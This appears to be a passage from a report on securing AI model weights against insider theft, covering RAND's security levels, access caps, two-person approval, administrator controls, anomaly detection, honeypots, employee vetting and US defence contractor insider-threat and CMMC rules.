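| Running any code on the weights behind an output limit | 100 | 1.0% |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 | 0.5% |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 | 0.2% |

There is no cap on the number of people who use the weights only through reviewed functions, but the more flexible functions are limited to people with a concrete need. No outside service may access the weights.

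The cap of 100 is twice the number of accounts in RAND's example of a monthly quota. At 1 GB each per month, 100 researchers could together take out 1.2 TB a year, which is more than an entire 1 TB model.

The caps are a compromise between experts who wanted to limit access to the low tens of people and those who thought that unnecessary or unworkable. The right cap depends largely on the kind of access, because a researcher who can only call a few reviewed functions adds far less risk than one who can open the weight files. RAND accordingly says that better interfaces ease the conflict between security and productivity. A cap in the low tens therefore seems sensible for people who can read or copy the full weights, but unnecessarily strict for everyone else.

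Experience elsewhere suggests that organisations often give powerful access to more people than need it. Unisys, an information technology company, found that it had more than 100 administrators for its Microsoft systems and cut the number to fewer than 15, according to Route Fifty's *Can the two-man rule foil insider threats?* (2013). This suggests that AI developers could also reduce the number of administrators, but it is weaker evidence that they could do the same for researchers, who may use their access every day.

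### Copies and expiring permissions

A cap on the number of people with access is of little use if the laboratory doesn't know where all the copies of the weights are. The official count would leave out the users and administrators of a forgotten copy on a research server. SL3's central storage is meant to prevent this. Training, research and production may each have a copy, but employees cannot simply make another.

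Even the 20 people who can make copies need approval each time from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, which must stay within the access control system, and the laboratory monitors and records the copying.

At SL3, permissions expire, so nobody has permanent access. Staff also read sensitive code through a web page instead of keeping it on their own machines. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a book by Google engineers, describes two ways to grant temporary access. A company can schedule it, such as for an engineer's turn on call, or grant it on request. It can also require a reason that software can check, such as the number of an open support case, and refuse access to records that don't belong to that case.

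Temporary access works better against a stolen account than against the account's owner. Suppose 200 researchers each need direct access to the weights for one week a year. Only about four of them have it at any moment, so an intruder who takes over one account at random probably cannot reach the weights with it. A malicious researcher, however, can wait for their week of access. In the headcount formula, *n* is still 200, so a laboratory that wants the benefit of a cap should count everyone who can obtain access during the year. RAND does not specify whether its caps count people this way.

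SL3 also requires security staff to review every sensitive action before it takes effect, and RAND accepts that this may cause a significant delay. Sensitive actions include direct access to the weights and changes to the code that guards them. Read literally, the rule would require a review every time a researcher ran new code behind the output limit, although RAND recommends letting researchers run code this way because it allows spontaneous work. A laboratory could perhaps review each grant of access and then monitor what the researcher runs.

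### How two-person approval works

Multiparty authorisation requires at least two people to approve a sensitive action. SL3 applies it to full copies of the weights and to changes to sensitive code, meaning code that can access the weights or affects the system's security.

Two-person approval has to cover changes to the code that protects the weights, because an insider could otherwise alter that code to steal them. For example, an engineer may be allowed to use the weights only through a program that returns text. If she can update that program by herself, she can add a function that returns the weights, then collect them without asking anyone for permission. She could achieve much the same by raising the output limit, switching off an alert or adding her own name to the list of authorised users.

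With the rule in place, her change would go through several steps:

1. She proposes the exact change, and the system records it.
2. Other people read it and decide whether to approve. SL3 requires at least two approvals, though it is unclear whether the author's own counts as one.
3. Security staff carry out their separate review.
4. The system installs the approved version and rejects any other. Barrett and colleagues recommend a digital signature for this, which shows that a file came from the place where the company keeps its reviewed code.

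RAND names three ways to bypass such an approval process. The software may have a feature that forces a change through without approval, an engineer may be able to edit the files without using the normal tools, or the approval system may have a flaw. SL3 requires the laboratory to block all three.

Emergencies make it difficult to limit access. A faulty update to the authorisation system could lock everyone out, including the people who need to repair it, so companies keep a "breakglass" mechanism that bypasses the system completely. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it largely to the engineers responsible for keeping services running, monitor every use and, for some systems, allow it only from specific rooms with extra physical security. They also warn that the records may be of limited help, because a log entry showing that someone opened an emergency session doesn't show what they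 did next, and a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many of the tools that record sessions.

A laboratory can allow emergency access without breaking SL3's ban on bypasses by requiring two people for that access too. Barrett and colleagues similarly suggest that a second person approve broad access when no specific procedure fits. SL5 goes further and prohibits spare keys to the weights, so a laboratory that loses its key permanently loses the data.

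Two-person approval can fail even when nobody bypasses it, because reviewers may approve requests carelessly. An engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over the desk, and Barrett and colleagues say that a system in which people cannot say no has little value. They propose letting approvers refer a request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check a share of all approvals. Suppose that each of two reviewers has a 30% chance of missing a well-disguised malicious change. Both will miss it 9% of the time if they judge it independently, but 30% of the time if the second approves whatever the first has approved.

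Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. A request for one narrow action is much easier to judge than a request for general control of a server. Teammates are often the best judges, because they know the work and can notice when a colleague keeps opening something the job doesn't require. A central security team knows each job less well but can spot a pattern across several teams.

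An insider might also fake the second approval from a colleague's computer. When a company's workstations are all alike, someone who can break into one can probably break into others. For its riskiest operations, Google asks the person making the request to confirm it on a secured phone. An insider can confirm their own request, so this helps against insiders only if the company also requires a second person. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of a change to the interface code, so that nobody can use several colleagues' machines to push it through overnight. Two employees working together to steal the weights are harder to stop, because both approvals are genuine.

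### Who restrains the administrators

Administrators manage the accounts, the approval software and the logs, and may be able to change the rules they are themselves subject to. Barrett and colleagues classify administrative access as high risk even where the data itself is open to the whole company, because an administrator can reduce logging, change encryption requirements or connect directly to a machine. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) already advised employers to take extra care with system administrators and to separate duties.

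For model weights, separating duties could mean that the person who maintains the servers cannot approve changes to the interface, and the person who manages accounts cannot grant themselves access. Neither should be able to alter the logs. From SL2 upward, the log system accepts new entries but no edits, although an administrator who controlled its software might be able to remove that restriction. SL4 prevents this by sending the logs through a one-way hardware link to a separate network.

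A laboratory can also reduce administrators' need for direct access to its machines. Google has been working towards a system in which engineers change its live services only through tools that make predictable, limited changes. When someone needs broader powers in an emergency, Barrett and colleagues suggest routing the work through a closely monitored intermediary machine. A colleague may have to approve each command, and the administrator's own computer may have no internet access, which would make it much harder to send the weights anywhere.

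With these measures in place, someone still has to control the other administrators' accounts. At SL3, the final safeguard against that person is mostly two-person approval.

### Whether two layers are independent

SL3 requires two independent layers, each of which must hold even if the other fails completely. Testers examine each layer separately and treat the failure of one as a failure of the whole system. RAND says this requirement is needed to withstand unknown software flaws and new methods of attack, which are mainly a concern with outsiders. RAND does not address whether one person may administer both layers.

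Requiring layers of defence to be independent implies that no one person should have full control of two of them. Suppose that the first layer is a permitted interface, the second is an output limit, and the same administrator has full control of both. To test the output limit, the laboratory has to assume that the interface has failed completely, and it could fail because its administrator is the thief. That person could also raise the output limit. The two layers are therefore not independent against their administrator, even if they share no code and run on different machines.

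This can matter more than the quality of either layer. Suppose that each layer stops 90% of attempts and that they fail independently, so that 1% of attempts get through. Now suppose that one attempt in twenty comes from the administrator of both layers, who always succeeds. The share that gets through is

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06, or 6%.

A third layer under the same administrator would reduce this only to about 5.1%, and even eight layers could not bring it below 5%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a laboratory should divide control of its existing layers before adding more.

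Separate administrators are not always enough. If both log in through the same account system, whoever can reset their passwords can act as either of them. An emergency key that opens both layers has the same effect, and so might a manager whom both administrators feel obliged to obey. Dividing control also takes more staff, since each layer needs someone to cover for absences. Having more privileged people can still be safer, as long as each of them can defeat only one layer.

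### Two-person rules in other fields

A familiar example of two-person control is two officers turning keys to launch a nuclear missile. *Two-Person Control* (Pedersen, 2017), a history written for Sandia National Laboratories, traces the practice to the protection of money and valuables. The practice later spread to fields including nuclear and chemical weapons, aviation, casinos, medicines and biosecurity. Missile silos have "No Lone Zones", where nobody may be alone, and SL5 similarly bars even authorised staff from using the system without another trusted person present.

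Pedersen distinguishes engineered controls, such as a vault that needs two combinations, from human controls, which depend on people following a procedure. Software that won't install a change with only one approval is an engineered control, while a policy requiring engineers to consult a colleague is a human control that a thief can ignore.

Even engineered controls can fail when the attacker has help. In 1983, robbers took three tons of gold from a Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow Airport, where two guards each knew part of the vault combination. An employee had given the robbers a key to the front door and told them which guards to threaten. The employee did not have the combination, and the vault opened only after six armed men had threatened the guards who did. In 2004, a gang seized the families of two officials at the Northern Bank in Belfast who both had vault keys, and left with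 £26.5 million. Neither robbery was the work of a lone insider, which fits the view that two-person control is much stronger against one employee than against a gang.

The closest parallel to an AI laboratory is probably the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million documents from its systems between August 2012 and May 2013. In June 2013 the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told Congress that about 1,000 system administrators had similar access in certain areas (The Washington Times, 2013). In July he announced that two administrators would have to work together to reach key information (Democracy Now!, *NSA Chief*, 2013). Server rooms would also require two people, though Schneier quotes a report that about 15,000 sites needed the change (*NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*). Alexander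 also planned to cut the number of administrators by about 90% (ITPro, *NSA to axe 90 per cent of system administrators*).

Three years later, auditors checked seven of the agency's 40 new security measures, choosing ones they thought carried a higher risk. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) found that the agency had implemented two of the seven, partly implemented two and failed to implement three effectively. Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms was one of the partly implemented measures. At three of the four sites they visited, the auditors found unlocked server racks, so anyone who got into the room could reach the equipment inside.

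The agency had even more trouble counting and reducing its privileged users. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, it did not know how many people had privileged access before the theft, and it no longer had the manually kept spreadsheet behind its first estimate. It withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. It then reported a reduction, but the number of privileged users rose steadily once people began to re-enrol. Managers replied that they had acted quickly in an emergency and had greatly improved security.

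The auditors checked whether the NSA had put the measures in place, but their report contains no test of whether two-person control would have stopped a thief. An AI laboratory has far fewer sites and administrators, so the same measures should be easier to introduce there. But the NSA had a large budget and a very strong reason to act, and in June 2015 it told Congress that it had completed 34 of the 40 measures. The auditors found the unlocked racks by visiting the rooms and trying them.

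## Vetting, monitoring and detecting employees

Even a laboratory that tightly limits access must let a few people reach the weights. An insider threat programme is meant to check those people before they get access and to notice if one of them later turns against the company. It combines personnel measures, such as screening and ways to report concerns, with software that monitors for unusual activity.

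### The programme at SL3

RAND's SL3 benchmark requires a background check on every employee. It also requires extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND does not specify what the screening should cover, but refers laboratories to guides by two US government bodies and Carnegie Mellon University.

The company trains its staff to recognise attempts to deceive or recruit them, and tells them what to report and how. Ideally, its security team also stages some such attempts to see whether employees report them. Anyone must be able to raise a security risk with the company's leaders, and the company has to investigate it. SL4 adds instructions for reporting outside the company, for example to the FBI, in case a senior manager is involved.

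The laboratory also tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights, because monitoring they don't know about might catch a thief but can't deter one. Employees don't need to know how it works, and at SL4 the laboratory runs some monitoring systems that most staff cannot see.

RAND suggests warning employees that the company will aggressively prosecute anyone who tampers with sensitive files, even through negligence, and says that having them sign a statement about this seems to improve compliance. But threatening to prosecute negligence could give employees a reason to hide careless mistakes, while at SL2 RAND wants them to be able to report a lost device without blame. A laboratory would probably do better to threaten prosecution only for deliberate acts.

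RAND says that it is unclear how well the integrity tests at SL4 predict behaviour, but that some kinds deter misconduct.

### What colleagues noticed in earlier cases

To show why reporting matters, RAND cites a finding that in almost 40 percent of exfiltration cases that ended in conviction, people had noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest. The figure comes from *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department of 83 publicly known cases of people who had taken the department's material without permission. All 83 were arrested after November 1985 and had pleaded guilty or been convicted by the end of 2017. Two researchers independently coded each case from public sources, using 392 variables.

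In 32 of the 83 cases (39%), someone had noticed concerning behaviour or a change in behaviour. Someone reported it in 23 of these, and there was no sign of a report in the other nine. Twenty-one insiders had talked about what they were doing to someone who was neither an accomplice nor their contact in a foreign service, usually a friend or colleague.

These figures support reporting less strongly than they first appear to. Signs noticed before the arrest may have come after the theft began, and 11 of the 83 had been taking material for more than ten years. The sample also excludes uncaught thieves, who may have given fewer signs. But the study relied on incomplete public sources, so colleagues may have noticed more than it could record.

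The study also has no comparison group of honest employees, so it can't show how often the same signs are innocent. Suppose that 39% of thieves and 5% of honest staff behave in a way that worries a colleague. In a company with 3,000 employees and one thief, about 150 honest people would worry a colleague, and anyone who did so would have roughly a 1 in 400 chance of being the thief. The 5% is invented, but stress, divorce and arguments with managers are common in any large workforce.

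Jaros and colleagues found no evidence that 74 of the 83 people in their study had taken their jobs in order to steal, so a check at hiring would have found little. This supports repeated screening, although the choice of warning signs matters. Money was the most common motive, recorded for 40 people, but only 21 showed any of the financial warning signs that US security vetting uses. Twelve showed signs of alcohol problems and 12 of drug use. The financial motive seemed to come more often from greed, which a credit report would not show, than from debt.

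### How software learns what is normal

Anomaly detection software looks for activity that departs from a baseline. It first records what each account normally does, such as when its owner logs in, which files they open and how much data they move. It then scores new activity by how far it differs from that person's past behaviour or that of colleagues in similar jobs. At SL3, the warning signs include a jump in data volume, unusually long connections and large outputs that are not readable text.

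Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues (2024) described Facade, a more elaborate system that Google has used since 2018. Facade represents each document, database table or internal website by the people who have used it. It represents each employee mainly by the people they work with, which it infers from meetings, code reviews and the management structure. A neural network then scores how badly the two match. An engineer gets a low score for opening her own team's design document and a high one for opening plans for an unannounced product that nobody she works with has opened.

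Google has too few known thefts to train such a network on. Instead, its software creates artificial anomalies by pairing one employee's circumstances with a file that a different employee opened, and the network learns to distinguish these pairs from real ones. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, an ideal network trained in this way ranks events by a quantity called lift:

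lift = how often this kind of employee opens the file ÷ how often employees in general open it.

Each frequency is a file's share of all file openings. If the file accounts for 1 in 100,000 openings across the company but 1 in 1,000 within one team, the lift for that team is 100, so a team member who opens it does not look suspicious even though the file is rarely opened overall. If it accounts for 1 in 10 million openings among the sales staff, their lift is 0.01, and a salesperson who opens it gets a high anomaly score.

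Kantchelian and colleagues say that Facade cannot detect misuse that looks like a person's everyday work, which makes it unsuitable for catching employees who abuse files relevant to their own jobs. This gap matters a great deal for model weights, because some researchers use them every day. Google had been running Facade for about four years when Linwei Ding began his unnoticed uploads. If the files were close to his own work, Facade would have been unlikely to flag him for opening them.

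### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when thieves are rare. Suppose that a laboratory has 3,000 employees, one of whom is a thief, and that its detector flags 90% of thieves and 1% of honest staff. The expected numbers are

correct alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9

false alarms = 2,999 × 0.01 ≈ 30.

The chance that a given alarm is right is therefore

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 30) ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

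If the software reassesses everyone each day, the laboratory could get 30 false alarms a day. The problem is worse for systems that assess single events. Kantchelian and colleagues give the example of a company that logs 10 million events a day, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces 10,000 alerts.

When 97% of alarms are false, an alarm justifies checking the logs but not accusing the employee. An investigator can start with the least intrusive check, such as whether a new project explains the activity, and question the employee only if there is no apparent innocent explanation. The laboratory can reasonably pause a large transfer immediately, because this delays an honest employee only briefly.

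Combining signals makes alarms much more reliable if the signals are independent. Suppose the laboratory applies a second test, with the same error rates, to everyone the first one flagged. The expected number of correct alarms falls to 0.81 and the number of false ones to 0.3, so an alarm raised by both tests is correct 73% of the time. However, the chance of catching the thief also falls, from 90% to 81%.

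In practice, signals often share an innocent cause. An engineer with a deadline may work at night and also move more data than usual. If 30% of the people wrongly flagged by the first test are also flagged by the second, nine false alarms remain and only 8% of double alarms are correct. The laboratory should therefore look for a second signal that a busy week would not trigger.

Kantchelian and colleagues found that the method of combining scores also matters. Facade groups a person's similar actions and adds up the highest score from each group, so someone who opens the same odd file fifty times does not outrank someone who opens five unrelated odd files. Adding or averaging all the scores required orders of magnitude more investigations to find as many attackers. Facade also discards an unusual event if several people with similar colleagues did similar things, since they probably shared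 a business reason.

Limiting access leaves fewer false alarms to investigate, though it does not make each alarm more reliable. If only 50 people can read the weights and they are no more likely to steal than anyone else, an alarm about one of them is still right about 3% of the time. But the detector would wrongly flag one of the 50 only every other round, which a security team can investigate properly, compared with 30 people per round for the whole company.

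### What honeypots add

The SL3 benchmark includes decoys, known as honeypots, that honest staff have no reason to touch. RAND suggests putting a fake copy of the weights on a badly secured server that no employee has access to, and not telling most staff that it exists.

The advantage is a low rate of false alarms. Suppose that a decoy attracts only 20% of thieves, but that just 1 in 10,000 honest employees stumbles on it. In the company of 3,000, the chance that an alarm is right is

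0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4, or 40%.

A decoy that misses most thieves can thus produce alarms that are far more believable than those from a detector that catches nearly all of them. Because fake files are also easy to create, this is a reason to include honeypots at SL3, even though many experts doubt them. However, a decoy works only on someone who is looking for a copy, such as an engineer without access, and is almost useless against a researcher who already has the real weights.

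### Tests on synthetic and real data

Companies rarely share records of what their employees do, so many researchers test their methods on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon University created by simulating a company. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) describes one widely used version, which covers 1,000 simulated employees over 17 months, 70 of them malicious. The proportion of malicious employees is 210 times that in the example of one thief among 3,000. If the detector from that example, whose alarms were right 3% of the time, were run on this dataset, its alarms would be right 87% of the time.

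Kantchelian and colleagues argue that the simulated staff also behave too predictably, so tests underestimate false alarms. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which presents a newer synthetic dataset, notes that CERT has none of the chat threads and work tickets found in a modern company's systems. Another version of CERT has only five insiders, and *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) warns against drawing broad conclusions from them. According to *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026), studies that use CERT often report measures that do not show the burden of false alarms.

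Good results on such data are therefore hard to interpret. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reduced false alarms on CERT from about 80 a day to six by requiring several kinds of evidence, but it wrongly describes the dataset as real. Gelman, Hastings and Kenley (2025), in *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection*, used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write system logs that contained a few signs of insider threats. The same model was then better than GPT-4o at finding them, perhaps partly because it had written the logs.

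Two studies from November 2026 used real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, where a team of testers had attacked the network through compromised accounts. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, ran the same kinds of detector on CERT and the Los Alamos records. Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, compared each user with their own history and with similar users.

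Kantchelian and colleagues tested Facade on Google's own staff. Fifteen employees volunteered to spend two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their normal work, using the access they already had. Their possible targets included AI research, such as model weights. The rules forbade them to take anything out of the company.

| Test | Data | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canale | CERT, synthetic | 1.5 to 5.4 false alarms a day | Found 46% to 47% of attacks |
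| Canale | Los Alamos, real | 7.5 false alarms a day | One correct alert, with evidence of 19 of 169 attack cases |
| Ghantasala and colleagues | Los Alamos, real | 9.5 alerts a day | Found 12% of attack days; about 5% of alerts were right |
| Kantchelian and colleagues | Google, real staff with volunteer attackers | 10 people investigated a day | Found three or four of 15 attackers |

Canale's two results suggest that success on synthetic data does not carry over well to real organisations. They differ partly because the Los Alamos data covers only logins, which leaves few signals to combine. In Canale's own simulation of a large technology company, linking signals from different systems raised the share of complex attacks detected from 62% to 81% with the same number of false alarms. But the best complete system detected 88% of the attack types that Canale had tuned it on and only 17% of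 the others.

Ghantasala and colleagues' more sophisticated model also did slightly worse at ranking attacks than a simpler one that only counted things such as logins, failures and computers used. Their 5% figure makes the method look better than it would on the full data, because they kept every attacked account but only a tenth of the rest. Neither Los Alamos result directly measures how well the methods catch employees using their own accounts, because the testers worked through other people's.

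Google's test is the most relevant of these, and its result is respectable for a company with more than 100,000 employees. If all fifteen volunteers were active in the same two weeks, ten investigations a day would total 140, with about one attacker found for every 40 people investigated. Kantchelian and colleagues optimistically assumed that an investigator would always recognise an attacker. Because the volunteers searched outside their normal work, the test does not show whether Google would detect a researcher who copies the model they work on.

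A company might use a language model to filter out false alarms. In Canale's simulation, this removed 90% of them but also dismissed between 31% and 44% of the real attacks. A stricter version, which let the model dismiss only lower-risk alerts, dismissed far fewer real attacks.

### Detecting a theft in time to stop it

An alarm after the weights have left comes too late, because the developer cannot recall a copy. A thief often takes documents over months or years, however, so even a late discovery protects those not yet taken.

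Facade ranks employees once a day on their previous seven days of activity. That could catch someone who spends weeks exploring, but it would be too late to stop a transfer that takes an hour. Canale simulated faster responses. Automatic containment stopped 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes, though two of its 16 daily actions targeted harmless activity. Having a person review every alert stopped 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, but required 76 reviews a day instead of six.

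At those speeds, either method could interrupt a 67-minute transfer of a 500 GB model, but both would typically be too late on the faster connection, where the transfer takes less than seven minutes. The speeds of both methods are simulated, and a real security team may be slower in the middle of the night.

Monitoring therefore works best together with limits on outgoing data. Suppose that a daily review has only a 1% chance of noticing a theft in progress. It will almost certainly miss one that takes an hour. If an output limit stretches the theft to 180 days, the chance of noticing it before it is complete is

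1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

### Privacy, fairness and dissent

Monitoring intrudes on thousands of honest employees to find a thief who may not exist. A company can intrude less by collecting less data. Kantchelian and colleagues say that Google excludes private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing from Facade, and explains the method to its staff. An AI laboratory could go further and concentrate on the servers that hold the weights, where a theft has to happen and the logs contain little about anyone's private life.

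Staff may also reasonably worry that the software will treat some groups as more suspicious than others. Google checks whether certain categories of employee are over-represented among the people Facade flags. The software's explanations for flagging someone are a less reliable safeguard. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* found that the behaviour cited in an explanation depends on whom the software compares the person with. An employee who has to respond to an alarm should therefore be able to see the underlying records.

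Screening by nationality is unfair to the people it singles out and a poor way to find thieves. Jaros and colleagues found no demographic profile apart from being male, and over half of their sample came from the armed forces, where most members are men. Of the 57 people whose origins were known, 40 were born in the United States. The study does not compare these figures with the workforce as a whole, so it cannot establish whether foreign-born staff pose a higher risk. Even a real difference would be of little use for screening. Suppose that 1,000 of a laboratory's 3,000 employees are foreign-born and that they are twice as likely to steal as the rest. If the company expects one thief in total, each foreign-born employee has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being a thief, and half of all thieves would be expected to come from the group that the company watches less.

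The risk to dissent is more serious, because an organisation can easily mistake criticism for disloyalty. Jaros and colleagues counted attendance at anti-government protests as a "concerning interest". Their ideological cases include Thomas Drake, an opponent of domestic spying whom many people regard as a whistleblower. An AI company that treated arguments about safety in the same way would discourage warnings that it needs to hear.

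Monitoring access to the weights need not discourage whistleblowing. A whistleblower has no use for a terabyte of weights, so a laboratory can watch them closely without searching employees' messages for signs of discontent. The laboratory can also keep reports about safety separate from reports about suspicious colleagues, so that leak investigators do not learn who has complained.

Strict vetting may also make it harder for a laboratory to recruit, since good researchers can choose employers that don't screen staff twice a year. RAND does not estimate the size of this effect. A laboratory can limit it by reducing the number of people whose work requires sensitive access, which the other SL3 measures already encourage. Staff without that access would need only the ordinary background check.

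Helping employees who are in trouble is less intrusive than watching them, and some indirect evidence supports it. Jaros and colleagues found that in 20 of the 83 cases, an event at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a security clearance, contributed to the decision to take material. They recommend training managers to defuse conflict and helping employees recover after serious disciplinary action, but they did not test whether such support prevents theft. It would still benefit many of the honest people whose behaviour worries their colleagues, and staff are more likely to report a concern about a colleague if they expect the company to help that person.

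A company that supports its employees still needs to close their accounts when they leave. The FBI's *Increase in Insider Threat Cases Highlight Significant Risks to Business Networks* (2014) warned that many dismissed employees had kept their access through remote-control software they had installed before leaving. The company should therefore also check a departing employee's computer and end every connection the same day.

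## What US defence contractors must do about insiders

Since November 2016, the US government has required contractors with access to classified information to run insider threat programmes. These contractors are a useful precedent for AI laboratories because they are also private companies that must protect valuable secrets from their own staff.

Many contractors must follow two separate sets of rules. The industrial security rule, 32 CFR Part 117, covers classified information. Other rules cover controlled unclassified information (CUI), such as technical drawings of military equipment, which the government has not classified but still requires companies to protect. The industrial security rule does not cover compliance with the CUI rules, according to its *§ 117.7 Procedures* in the eCFR. RAND based SL3 partly on the CUI rules, which require much less protection against insiders than the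 industrial security rule does.

### The rule for classified work

A company must qualify for access to classified information before any of its employees can. Under the eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the government must first find that the company's access would meet a legitimate need of the US or a foreign government. Each employee then needs a favourable eligibility decision (commonly called a security clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know, according to the eCFR. Need-to-know means that the person's work requires that particular information, so an engineer with a clearance who works on radar has no right to read submarine plans.

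Before granting a clearance, the government investigates matters such as a person's criminal record, finances, drug use and foreign ties. It used to repeat the investigation about every five years for Top Secret clearances and every ten for Secret ones. Continuous vetting has largely replaced that cycle. Computers now regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert an investigator when something new appears. This is an improvement because, under a five-year cycle, trouble that began at a random point would on average start two and a half years before the next investigation. But continuous vetting finds only trouble that leaves a record, and a grievance or a change of beliefs usually leaves none.

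The company must also appoint a senior official to run its insider threat programme. This official must gather relevant information from across the company, which could include computer logs and personnel files, and report signs of a threat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies the same rule to the nuclear companies it licenses. Its guidance, *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*, lists the minimum standards, which include training for cleared staff and user activity monitoring on every classified computer system. Such monitoring records what each person does on a machine, such as which files they open, copy or print. The government had no similar mandate for its own unclassified networks when Federal News Network published *How monitoring user activity on unclassified networks can help protect classified networks*.

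Every year the company inspects its own programme, and its most senior manager certifies in writing that it has done so and has corrected any problems. Government reviewers also visit, sometimes without warning. For most defence contractors they come from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). According to DCSA's *Insider Threat*, the agency checks for the minimum requirements and has been developing a way to judge how mature each programme is. Until that method is in use, reviewers may not be able to distinguish a programme that exists mostly on paper from one that would catch a thief.

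Of the rule's requirements, the reporting duties probably differ most from ordinary company practice. According to the eCFR, a contractor must promptly report any actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage to the FBI in writing. It must also report adverse information about any cleared employee to the government, but it may not pass on rumours. This duty continues after the employee leaves, which makes it harder for a contractor to dismiss someone quietly and leave the next employer to discover the problem. Courts have held that a contractor may not be liable for defamation over a report the rule requires. Contractors must also report suspicious approaches to cleared staff, whatever the nationality of the person making them.

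### The rules for unclassified information

The basic standard for CUI is SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Defence contracts use Revision 2, which has 110 requirements. A companion publication, SP 800-172, adds 35 enhanced requirements for information that state-backed hackers are especially likely to want.

For years the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, mostly relied on contractors to say whether they met the standard. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check. CMMC has three levels:

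| Level | Information covered | Requirements | Assessor under the full scheme | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic information about a government contract | 15 | The contractor, every year | Yes |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or an approved outside assessor, every three years | Self-assessment only |
| 3 | CUI at risk from state-backed hackers | The same 110, plus 24 from SP 800-172 | Government assessors, every three years | No |

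The last column reflects a sudden change of policy. The first phase of CMMC began in November 2025 and relies on self-assessment. The second would have brought in outside assessors on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended it on 13 July, according to its *About CMMC*. Contractors still have to meet SP 800-171, and the government will check some of them itself. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), a law firm, told contractors to expect the department to remove requirements for outside certification from existing contracts.

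Small firms had complained about the cost. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that over half supported the pause. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wanted a scheme that depended less on assessments at a single point in time. According to Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II*, the department had also asked which SP 800-171 controls meaningfully reduce risk, which suggests it lacked good evidence on this even though it had required all 110 for years. By late October its task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

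The suspension makes it harder to verify a contractor's security but doesn't change SL3's requirements for an AI laboratory. RAND wanted laboratories to adopt the top level's measures, and they can do that without a certificate. The department settled those measures in October 2024, a few months after RAND published its report. Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 3* (2025) explains that a contractor must first complete Level 2 and then score at least 80% on the Level 3 assessment. The 24 added requirements count equally, so meeting 20 is enough for a provisional pass. The contractor then has 180 days to meet the rest, although it can't postpone certain requirements.

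### What the requirements do against an employee

Most of the CUI requirements were written with hackers in mind, but some also restrict employees. The table sorts the main ones by their likely effect on a lone insider. NIST and the department do not divide the requirements this way, so the sorting is an inference.

| Effect | SP 800-171 | Added at CMMC Level 3 | Rule for classified work |
|---|---|---|---|
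| Limits what the employee can reach | Access only as the job requires; division of duties; screening before access; prompt removal of leavers | Protection of systems when worrying information about an employee emerges | Clearance, continuous vetting and need-to-know |
| Restricts or detects copying | Control of removable media; logs that identify each user; monitoring of outgoing traffic | Controlled transfers between networks; a security centre that works around the clock | User activity monitoring |
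| Mainly keeps outsiders out | A second proof of identity at login; malware scans; blocking of network traffic by default | Searches for hidden intruders; simulated attacks; plans for supplier risks | Approved safes and vaults |

The first column contains a reasonable set of basic defences. SP 800-171 even requires companies to divide duties in order to prevent wrongdoing by one person acting alone. But its requirements are general. For example, a company can meet the requirement to control removable media with a written policy and a list of approved drives, which wouldn't stop an employee from filling an approved drive with stolen data.

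Level 3 adds little about insiders. Only one of its 24 added requirements is about what a company should do when it learns something worrying about a particular employee. Most of the others help a company find, resist or recover from a skilled intruder.

The department also left out of Level 3 two of the enhanced requirements in SP 800-172 that would do most against a lone insider: dual authorisation, under which two people must approve a critical operation, and enhanced screening that the company repeats at intervals. RAND's SL3 list includes both a two-person rule and screening every six months, so a laboratory would miss these measures only if it treated CMMC Level 3 as a substitute for SL3.

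### Why SL3 can forbid reading

The biggest difference between the two standards is that SL3 bans direct read access to the weights, while SP 800-171 has nothing similar. An engineer who needs a drawing of an aircraft part opens the file and probably saves a copy on a company computer. This complies with the rule on access if the job requires it. The same is broadly true of classified work, although the engineer may have to read the drawing in a guarded room.

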